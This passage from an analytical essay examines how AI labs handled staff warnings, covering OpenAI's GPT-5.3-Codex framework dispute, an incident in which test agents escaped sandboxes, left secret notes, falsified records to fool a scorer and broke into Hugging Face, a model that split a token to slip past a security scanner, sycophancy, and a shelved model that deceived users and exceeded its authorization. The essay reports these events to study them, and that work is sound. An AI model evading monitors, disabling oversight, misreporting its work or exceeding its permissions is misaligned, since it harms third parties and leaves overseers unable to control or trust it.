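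The wording of the safeguards list favors the critics, and two other passages in the framework strengthen their case. The first, a separate entry on long-range autonomy, proposes a misalignment report for any model that has such autonomy and a High rating in any category. If the cybersecurity rule also depended on autonomy, that entry would already cover it, and there would be little reason to list the safeguard under cybersecurity too. The second passage lists arguments a company can make when it reports on its safeguards, including that the model can't act autonomously. So weak autonomy seems to be something a company can argue in the report rather than a reason to skip writing one.

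OpenAI's reading has some basis in the framework, which describes the listed safeguards as "guidelines" and the response to long-range autonomy as "potential". At least one outsider also noticed the problem when the framework first appeared. A footnote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 text, suggested that the misalignment safeguards might apply only to models with long-range autonomy, and called the matter unclear. This supports OpenAI's claim that the wording was ambiguous. But it casts some doubt on OpenAI's statement, made ten months later in the document that announced the launch, that it had only "recently realized" this. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not think the wording was ambiguous.

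Suppose OpenAI is right about the text. The company then has to show that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, and the evidence in the system card is mixed:

- The model completed 80% of a set of simulated network attacks, against 53% for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. In the section on these tests, OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".
- An American government institute, CAISI, saw the model still making new findings after tens of hours of work on difficult hacking tasks.
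- Irregular, a security company, gave the model a harder set of attacks with many stages, and it solved none of them.
- OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, such as a public benchmark of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands.

To meet the framework's bar for autonomy, a model must be able to carry out something like a major cyberattack without human direction, deceiving people where necessary. Irregular's result suggests GPT-5.3-Codex fell short. OpenAI's spokesperson said internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had reached the same conclusion.

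OpenAI handled its uncertainty about the model inconsistently. In cybersecurity, it was not sure that the model was High, but it applied the High safeguards against outside attackers because it could not rule that out. For autonomy, it treated a lack of evidence as reason enough not to apply High safeguards. OpenAI may have considered misuse by outsiders the more urgent danger, and its work on that side included more than 3,500 hours of attempts to break the safeguards. But Apollo Research, which tested the same model, found that it was better at sabotaging AI research than any model it had tested before, and warned against relying too heavily on arguments that a model is incapable of harm. Apollo also found that the model rarely tried to deceive anyone.

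On balance, the critics have the better reading of the rule, and OpenAI has a reasonable but unproven argument that the model was not dangerous in the relevant way. No court has ruled on either point. In February, California's attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. In November, the state sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The lawsuit centers on the Hugging Face attack in July.

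OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI company has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The attorney general also cited an October report by OpenAI that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and turn off monitoring, which safeguards against misalignment during internal use are meant to prevent.

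### What could an outsider have seen?

In each case some facts were visible from outside and others were not.

| Case | Visible to anyone | Known only inside |
|---|---|---|
| Bing in India | A chatbot behaving strangely | Which model it used, and that the board had not approved it |
| GPT-4 Turbo | The release | Whether it needed a review, and what executives told each other |
| Anthropic's evaluations | The policy | How testers had run the evaluations, and when they finished |
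| GPT-4.1 | A release without a system card | What safety tests OpenAI had run |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | The rule, the High rating and the limits of the monitoring | Whether anyone at OpenAI objected |

Outsiders can catch a company breaking a published rule, sometimes within days. If the rule or the approval is private, the public learns of a breach only when someone inside talks or the company admits it. Published frameworks are therefore more useful than their vague wording suggests, because they let watchdog groups make some of the complaints that employees would otherwise have to risk their jobs to make.

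The Midas Project could make its case about GPT-5.3-Codex only because OpenAI had admitted in the system card that its monitoring was inadequate. Without that admission, outsiders would have known the rule but not the facts needed to judge whether the company had followed it. Companies may learn from this to disclose less or to write looser rules. SB 53 discourages this by banning misleading statements, but a company can leave out a great deal without legally misleading anyone.

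### Why did no employee raise the GPT-5.3-Codex point in public?

No OpenAI employee is known to have done so. The simplest explanation is that nobody needed to, because everything in the Midas Project's case was public on the day of the launch and the press reported the story five days later. An employee could have added only what colleagues had said in private, and OpenAI treats that sort of disclosure as misconduct.

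Staff may also have agreed with the company. Someone who had seen GPT-5.3-Codex go off track on long tasks could honestly believe that the extra safeguards were unnecessary, regardless of what the framework required. Others may have raised the issue internally and accepted the answer. Staff can ask for a summary of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, so they could check the reasoning without going to a journalist.

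There are signs that people at OpenAI discussed the problem. Somebody had to compare the rule with the launch and see that they did not obviously match before anyone could write that the wording was ambiguous. Somebody also drafted the sentence about inadequate monitoring, and others let it through. These may have been staff who were worried about AI risk, or lawyers preparing for SB 53. Either way, the admission was an inconvenient result, and it reached people who could act on it.

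In the earlier cases, such knowledge also stayed inside the company for some time. OpenAI's directors knew about the Indian test before they dismissed Altman in 2023, but the public did not learn of it until 2024. The Preparedness team's warning about the GPT-4o schedule took three months to reach the newspapers.

Public silence is therefore weak evidence that nobody objected internally. Suppose, for illustration, that one internal objection in ten becomes public. An outsider who thought there was a 50% chance that somebody at OpenAI had objected to the GPT-5.3-Codex decision, and then heard nothing, should lower that estimate only to about 47%.

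OpenAI could reduce this guesswork by publishing how many reports of noncompliance it receives and how many it upholds, since it promises in its framework to track these reports and investigate them appropriately. Otherwise, the information will most likely come from lawsuits. McCauley's account of the GPT-4 Turbo launch came out in a lawsuit about OpenAI's corporate structure, and California's case could reveal internal objections in the same way.

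## What had OpenAI staff warned about before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026?

The complaints about GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-5.3-Codex concerned harm that hurried or incomplete testing might allow. In July 2026, an OpenAI test directly caused harm. Months earlier, employees had told executives that the company was not properly monitoring such tests. The executives might have prevented the attack if they had listened.

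### The attack

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The models ran as agents, which carry out long series of actions on their own. OpenAI meant to keep them offline and apart from one another, but they got around both restrictions. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently looking for clues about how OpenAI would score the test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents exchanging messages, about 700 of which joined the attack. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents obtained passwords and similar credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

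### The employees' emails

Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives because they worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, New York Times, September 29). The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures.

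The emails are stronger evidence than the recollections behind the GPT-4o and o3 stories because the employees wrote them before the attack. Hindsight can't have changed the wording, although it may have influenced which emails the sources showed the reporters. The full article, which DT Next carried, does not give the date of the emails, the names of the executives who answered or the jobs of the two employees.

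Two employees also told the newspaper that staff had raised concerns for months about the safety of testing, including that there was too little monitoring. Staff had also asked about weaknesses in the kind of software OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety. The two employees said that each time, the company dismissed the questions or acted too slowly.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company took any security concern seriously and had internal channels for reporting safety issues. He said it was still developing its security practices but recognized "a need to move faster". The article reports no denial that the emails exist or that executives answered as described. The Times has a conflict of interest because it is suing OpenAI over copyright, which the article discloses. But OpenAI has the emails and could easily expose an outright fabrication.

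Outside researchers described a similar reception. In July the security company Hacktron told OpenAI it had found a way into OpenAI's systems. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote in a shared channel that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologized, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. The flaw was unrelated to the attack on Hugging Face, but the exchange makes the employees' account of how OpenAI received bad news more believable.

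### Red flags that other staff described

Soon after the attack became public, Reuters reported several earlier signs of trouble. Models had reportedly shut down monitoring systems during earlier tests, and an agent had left notes explaining how to get around internal restrictions, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*. Three people told Reuters about the notes, according to Security Affairs, a cybersecurity news site. Four people familiar with OpenAI's training procedures said the company often ran many evaluations at once, which produced so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up.

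An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the reports contained "several inaccuracies" but gave no examples when asked. OpenAI's own investigation later supported at least part of the reports. It showed that agents had been leaving notes since May, often as a form of memory, and that other agents had found the notes and answered them.

An anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth for *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. The employee said OpenAI carefully monitored what agents did on its internal coding platform but ran evaluations on a separate system, which it did not monitor by default. In August, OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident".

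Employees who spoke to Wired blamed the rush to ship products. Their explanation fits the executives' answer to the emails, but they gave it after the attack, so it doesn't show that they had warned anyone. The same is true of much of what staff told Reuters and TIME. They described signs that existed before July but didn't establish who had reported them or to whom. Only the emails show employees raising the problem with people who could have fixed it.

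The rush to release is compatible with the chief scientist's explanation that OpenAI had underestimated the model. A launch date gives executives a motive to think a model is harmless, and if they think that, they will see less reason to delay its tests.

### From warning to disclosure

OpenAI's technical report makes it possible to set the warnings beside what the company noticed at the time.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Source |
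|---|---|---|
| Months before the attack | Two employees tell executives that monitoring during tests is inadequate; executives answer that the tests must move fast | Frenkel and colleagues |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission; an internal team notices this, along with an agent using an improvised message board | OpenAI |
| June 27 | A security alert leads responders to agents using the message board; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | OpenAI |
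| July 5–7 | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident, makes repairs and resumes its cybersecurity tests | OpenAI |
| July 8 | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board | OpenAI |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible | Booth |
| July 17 | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the attack affected its data | OpenAI |
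| July 19–20 | An alert about activity inside OpenAI leads staff to the connection with Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible | OpenAI |
| August 26 | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports | OpenAI |
| September 29 | The New York Times reports the employees' emails, a day after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | DT Next |

The team noticed the unauthorized internet access in May, more than six weeks before the break-in, and the June alert came two weeks before it. Responders in June identified the message board, but OpenAI wrote that the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know about the board or why communication between agents mattered. Their repairs happened to wipe the board, and the tests started again.

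This was partly a failure to pass information along. OpenAI does not say whether the team that made the May observation reported it to more senior staff, so there is no way to tell whether its members kept quiet, told the wrong people or did not realize it was important. Even a tester who is candid with a manager can have no effect if the manager doesn't know who else needs the information.

The June decision is harder to excuse. Staff received an alert, traced it to a test and decided to let the test continue. But some alarming activity is normal in a test of hacking ability, because OpenAI has asked the models to attack something. They may have seen the activity as part of the test.

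### Would better monitoring have stopped the attack?

The two employees had warned that OpenAI would not see what its models were doing, and they were right. They are not known to have predicted that a model would break into another company. The article doesn't describe any specific proposal from them. They might have wanted software that reads a model's reasoning, more people to watch the tests, or a delay until OpenAI had either.

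OpenAI already had a suitable tool in chain-of-thought monitoring, which uses software to review the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The company was applying it to many training runs and to most of its employees' use of coding agents. OpenAI says the system it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called reading agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring", according to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026).

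However, OpenAI had improved that system after the attack, using what it learned about the agents' behavior. A monitor will do well on an incident its designers have studied. The version available in the spring might have raised the alarm later, or missed the early activity among many less serious alerts.

The outside investigators did not check OpenAI's claim. Two of them worked for METR, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices and focused on the agents' behavior between July 7 and 13. Their assignment did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or planned fixes, and they did not see OpenAI's report before it was published.

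The investigators did find evidence that makes the claim more plausible. Many agents aimed to falsify the record of their actions to fool the test's automatic scorer, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained some successful falsification. But the agents did not seem to be trying to disguise their reasoning, and they often wrote openly that their actions were unauthorized, so a monitor reading that reasoning would have had plenty to find. Ryan Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood, cautioned that future models might not reason in ordinary language, which would make this kind of monitoring much harder, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

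If OpenAI had added monitoring in the spring without a rule for when to pause, staff might still have let the test continue after a warning, as those on call did on June 27. The company has since told responders to pause an activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false positive.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose executives had agreed to the employees' request. If the new monitoring had an 80% chance of covering this test and a 90% chance of catching the activity in time, and staff then had a 50% chance of stopping the test, the chance of preventing the break-in would be 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 36%. If a rule about pausing raised the last figure to 90%, the total would nearly double, to about 65%.

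OpenAI could also have prevented the attack in ways that had little to do with monitoring:

- Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever correctly solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and some may have had no solution. These tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Removing them, or giving the agents a safe way to give up, would have taken away much of the reason to cheat.
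- OpenAI found afterwards that its models' tendency to break into surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. But restoring all the usual protections might have defeated the purpose of the test.
- During training, OpenAI had sometimes rewarded models for getting around obstacles in ways it did not intend. Correcting this earlier might have made the agents less likely to try, though it would have required OpenAI to notice the problem in time.

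The executives' stated reason for moving fast, to release models on schedule, also only partly fits the attack. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release drove most of the attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could use, played a smaller part. Release pressure may still explain why OpenAI had not built monitoring into its tests in general, but it is less convincing as the direct reason for leaving the research model unmonitored.

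Events since August suggest that monitoring would have reduced the risk but not removed it. In September OpenAI disclosed that its latest model had got past new safeguards and reached the internet, and a review found other unauthorized access that had gone unnoticed. The employee who spoke to TIME said OpenAI always tried to close the gaps that let models escape but could not anticipate every creative thing an AI might do.

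The evidence supports the employees' main point that OpenAI should have been monitoring these tests. Monitoring would probably have shortened the incident. It might well have protected Hugging Face too, but only if staff had also been willing to interrupt a test because of what they saw.

### One warning among many

People who know how a story ended tend to overestimate how clear the signs were, and the reporting on OpenAI's documents shows this. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In a blog post published the same day, OpenAI wrote "should have" instead. The Next Web then went further with the headline *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. An earlier response might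 have prevented the breach, but OpenAI had not claimed that it would.

The emails present a similar difficulty. Executives at a large company receive many worried messages, and an accident makes one of them stand out. Suppose, for illustration, that staff raise 40 separate concerns in half a year and that each has a 5% chance of resembling the next accident. The chance that at least one of them will is

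1 − 0.95^40 ≈ 87%

A journalist could then find an email that seemed to predict almost any accident, even if executives had treated every concern sensibly. To judge the executives fairly, we would need to know what else staff were warning about at the time and how many of those problems never happened. OpenAI has not published a list of those warnings and their outcomes.

This objection is weaker here because the employees had identified a general gap in monitoring, which would have mattered in many different accidents, rather than predicting one unusual event. Others at the company also reportedly raised the same problem over several months. After the attack, OpenAI accepted the substance of the employees' complaint. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning, a form of training by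 reward.

Epoch AI, a research organization, concluded that the exact details of the attack were hard to foresee, but that independent tests had already shown what the models could do. With their safeguards off, models could find flaws in real software and build working attacks, and the UK's AI Security Institute had found that GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently take over undefended simulated company networks. But Hugging Face had defenses that those tests did not include.

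One of the three outside investigators published an essay about the incident, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence. If someone who studies AI risk for a living was surprised, OpenAI's executives could hardly have expected hundreds of agents to cooperate in an attack on that particular company. But they still had enough reason to watch the tests, because they knew that their models were good at hacking and employees had told them that nobody was properly monitoring what the models did.

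### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, accusing it of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, a legal term for endangering the community. He wants a court to order changes at the company and make it give up profits from the conduct, according to the Associated Press. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state is also seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

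The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state makes these allegations "on information and belief", meaning it believes them but does not claim firsthand knowledge.

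OpenAI's reports establish some of the facts, including the missing monitoring and the signs that staff noticed in May and June. The state still has to prove that OpenAI acted unlawfully. It must also support its broader accusations that the company misled the public about how closely it supervised testing and that its culture put growth ahead of safety.

Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out about the attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. In the technical report, OpenAI says that its investigation began with its own internal alert on July 19 and that it then contacted Hugging Face. Reuters' sources say OpenAI made the discovery after Hugging Face's public announcement on July 16, which is compatible with either account.

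Bonta also called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). The state says OpenAI itself told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Without a breakdown, the figure could include agents that did little harm. The figure would be stronger evidence that OpenAI should have expected the attack if many of the incidents happened before July. The complaint describes at least one earlier incident, in which OpenAI models allegedly took non-public data from Australian government websites in June.

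The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's claim that the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Pusateri's reply that OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and correct its models' behavior and would keep working constructively with the attorney general's office. Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed that their own models escaped tests and attacked outside systems, which supports OpenAI's complaint that the state is singling it out but does not refute the allegation that it supervised its tests badly.

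The state's summary of its case, at the opening of the complaint, relies on signs that the agents had escaped and does not mention the employees' emails. Reports on the suit by AFP, the Associated Press and CBS News do not mention the emails either. The state may not have had copies, since it says that OpenAI handed over little. It also does not need to show that any employee had complained to argue that the company missed the signs.

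The emails would matter more to the claim that OpenAI *knowingly* tested dangerous models without enough monitoring, because a company can miss an alert by accident, but executives who answered a warning can't say that nobody told them. The complete exchange could also help OpenAI if it showed that the employees were worried about different models, or that the executives had reasons beyond the release date for going ahead.

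## When has a warning changed a release?

The OpenAI employees who wrote to executives about missing monitoring failed to slow the tests down. Other warnings have delayed or stopped a model. A warning that OpenAI overruled in April 2025 helps show what made the difference, because the company later published an unusually frank account of why it went ahead.

### The update that flattered ChatGPT's users

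On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company checked such updates. Automated tests measured skills such as mathematics and programming, and safety evaluations mostly covered harm that a malicious user could do. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. Experienced staff also talked to the model to judge whether it behaved as it should, which they called "vibe checks".

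The automated tests looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the update, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation that could settle the question, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company trusted the users' reactions and launched the update.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong with the update. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. The update had been in use for roughly five days.

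OpenAI does not name the testers or the people who overruled them. The testers were model designers whose job was to judge how a model behaves, and nothing in its account suggests that they feared a catastrophe. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI now thinks their impressions hinted at something important, but that is much easier to see in hindsight.

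### Why the scores won

An executive who hears that a model feels off can't tell how bad the problem is, or whether testers say the same about most new models. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, pointed out that odd models are common in AI development and can be very hard to diagnose. He estimated that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before a release. The testers' unease was one of them, and nearly all the others looked fine.

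Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks. The A/B test deserved particularly little weight because OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the update's reward signals, then judged the finished model partly by the same kind of ratings. If users reward flattery, training will produce more of it, and it will look like an improvement in the A/B test. Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behavior, later said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used this feedback, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*.

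Some invented numbers show how a sensible executive could get this wrong. Say that one update in ten has a serious flaw in its behavior, and that expert testers sense something off in 80% of flawed updates and 30% of sound ones. When they complain, the chance of a flaw is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 23%

If the executive believes that 90% of sound updates pass an A/B test but only 20% of flawed ones do, a pass lowers the chance of a flaw to about 6%, and launching looks reasonable. But if users enjoy the flaw, perhaps 95% of flawed updates will pass. A pass then leaves the chance of a flaw at about 24%, so the executive learns almost nothing from it.

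Whether a 24% risk justifies a delay depends on the downsides of delaying, which would probably have been small here. OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it in advance, so, unlike with the original GPT-4o, there was no public launch date to miss.

The testers would have had a stronger case if they had backed their impression with a measurement. For example, they could have shown the old and new versions the same 200 bad business plans and counted how often each version praised them. If praise had risen from 30% of the answers to 50%, chance would have been a very unlikely explanation. But the testers would have had to suspect flattery first, and then be given time to check.

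After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It also promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions or a rough proxy. The new tests are probably the more dependable change, because they give worried testers a score to cite. Executives must still choose to believe testers' impressions when the scores look good.

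### A pause during internal use

In spring 2026, OpenAI gave some staff access to a model that could work on its own for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous claim in geometry. It also did things that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not caught, and the company suspended access.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives two examples. In one, a model was competing in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's internal Slack, but the contest's instructions said to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox (the sealed environment meant to contain it) and submitted its work to GitHub.

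In the other example, the model tried to get private solutions that other systems had submitted to the same problem. A security scanner blocked it after detecting an access token, a kind of password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them only when needed, so the scanner never encountered the whole token. It wrote openly that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

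Staff turned these failures into new evaluations. They also trained the model to remember its instructions during long sessions and built a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions, since each step can look harmless by itself. The monitor can pause the model and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behavior, and the company judged everything they missed to be low-severity.

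That judgment is debatable. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command to shut down every process it was allowed to stop on the machine, and the command failed only because it timed out. In another, it tried and failed to access other employees' computing environments.

OpenAI does not say who noticed the original behavior, who ordered the pause or how long it lasted. The evidence was strong because staff had records of what the model had done and could recreate the situations. The disruption was fairly small. No customer was waiting for the model, but some employees lost access to a useful tool for a time, and the first version of the new safeguards interrupted their work more than necessary.

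Staff had regained access several weeks before OpenAI published its account on July 20, so the pause was not a response to the Hugging Face attack earlier that month. OpenAI had not applied the lessons widely enough to prevent that attack, because its hacking tests still ran without this kind of monitoring.

Outsiders know about this pause only because OpenAI chose to write about it, and companies may have quietly heeded many other warnings. One example surfaced in November 2026, when HotNews.ro's *Angajați ai celor mai mari companii de AI se tem*, a Romanian report on employees' fears about AI, mentioned that Anthropic's researchers had discarded three days of training for a model called Claude Mythos Preview in February after finding unwanted behavior. A later internal review found problems in more than 10% of the training environments then in use, including tasks on which the model could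 cheat. Someone must have reported the behavior and persuaded colleagues to discard the work, but no one has publicly described how that happened.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October as an update to the flagship model it had begun releasing earlier that month. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to accurately disclose what it had done. The model also tended to go beyond what users had authorized without checking with them. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that the model sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe.

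This time the testers had scores. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. The newspaper did not name them, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, has sections on whether the model obeys restrictions and whether it deceives users. One test checks what the model does when its search tool is broken. In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI used its deception tests mainly to track progress, and poor results did not usually block a launch.

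Jain explained the decision to the press, but the coverage does not establish who made it, who first reported the problem, or whether anyone argued for launching anyway. It also isn't clear that the Preparedness Framework affected the decision. The framework ties safeguards to dangerous capabilities, but Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and telling users what it had done. OpenAI has not published a score that a model must reach to meet this bar.

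Jain also described a trade-off. GPT-6.1 Astra was more likely than its predecessor to finish difficult tasks rather than succumb to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping early. But a model that keeps going despite obstacles may also keep going past limits that somebody set on purpose. The testers were therefore reporting a problem with the persistence that product teams had wanted.

OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, 50 days after it shelved GPT-6.1 and 17 to 47 days after GPT-6.1's planned launch, depending on the intended date in October. It's hard to say how much of this delay the test results caused, because OpenAI had also briefly paused training of its most capable systems. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that training had only recently resumed after that pause. Customers still had GPT-6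 Astra in the meantime, so OpenAI gave up less by shelving GPT-6.1 than it would have by canceling a flagship.

The replacement had a similar weakness. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", and the blogger thezvi quotes the card's summary of the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of this general kind, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its written reasoning.

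OpenAI rejected GPT-6.1 partly because it reported its work less honestly than GPT-6 Astra did, then released GPT-6.2, which was also worse than GPT-6 Astra on at least one measure of honest reporting. GPT-6.2 may still have been a big improvement on GPT-6.1, whose scores OpenAI has not published. But OpenAI seems to judge each model as a whole rather than block a release over any single decline in honesty.

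### Staff who doubt that some models can ever be released

A week after GPT-6.2 came out, Mills (2026) reported a much broader warning in the Axios article *AI employees sound alarm*. More than two dozen sources familiar with debates at OpenAI and Anthropic said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. These models had been difficult, and sometimes perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

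The sources gave two technical reasons: more capable models get better at cheating to earn rewards in training, and the most advanced ones had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version to satisfy whoever was checking it. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people would be able to trick them "successfully", and that many current safety methods would then stop working.

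Employees also said they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought their leaders had lost touch with how serious the risks were. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold models back "even when it costs us". The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security.

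Anthropic has a point about internal models, since an OpenAI research model that no customer could use drove most of the attack on Hugging Face. The attack weakens the case of employees who want to keep the strongest models inside the companies, but it supports those who want training to stop. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* noted that no executive had answered the specific allegation about profits, though Anthropic's statement about costs comes closest.

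The article is good evidence that these doubts exist at both companies but weaker evidence of how common they are. The sources were anonymous and included people outside the companies. The article does not name a model that staff want to block or give a test result that an outsider could examine. Neither company had yet announced a release for these employees to oppose, so it is too early to say whether their warning was heeded or overruled.

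On November 30, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company would delay pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, he called the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said Anthropic could wait longer if its safety progress was unsatisfactory. He also wanted the US government to have the power to halt development of models that are too powerful to contain easily.

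This was probably the delay that Anthropic's spokesperson had already mentioned to Axios, in which case the article did not cause it. Employees may have pushed for it privately, but Amodei's announcement doesn't show that. Hours later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay calling for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, but they did not announce a new pause.

The delay did not obviously hurt Anthropic with investors. Its shares, which had begun trading two weeks earlier, rose more than 10% that day. However, they were recovering from a fall the week before, and Reuters had reported that Anthropic was about to announce something related to encryption, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

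### Evidence, rules, sponsors and pressure

A measurable result, a rule agreed in advance, support from someone senior, and pressure from outside the company could plausibly help a warning succeed.

| Case | Measurable result | Pre-agreed rule | Senior sponsor | Outside pressure at the time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | No, only an impression | None for sycophancy | None known | Little before launch, more once users had it | Launched, then withdrawn |
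| Long-running model, spring 2026 | Yes, recorded incidents | None published | Not named | None known | Paused, then restored with new safeguards |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Yes, worse scores in two evaluations | A general promise to block launches over deception | Jain, at least in public | Heavy | Shelved; replacement released in November |
| Unreleased models, November 2026 | None made public | None known that would settle it | Both chief executives favor limits in general | Heavy | Undecided |

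The clearest difference between the overruled warning and the heeded ones is the evidence. Testers needed something a skeptical colleague could examine, though not necessarily a score. The records of what the long-running model had done were enough. The employees who emailed OpenAI's executives about monitoring were at a disadvantage because they were pointing out that the company was failing to collect evidence.

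Good evidence of a problem does not always stop a release. OpenAI launched o3 in April 2025 even though Apollo Research had caught the model breaking a limit and lying about it. GPT-6.1 Astra had similar faults but was never released to the public.

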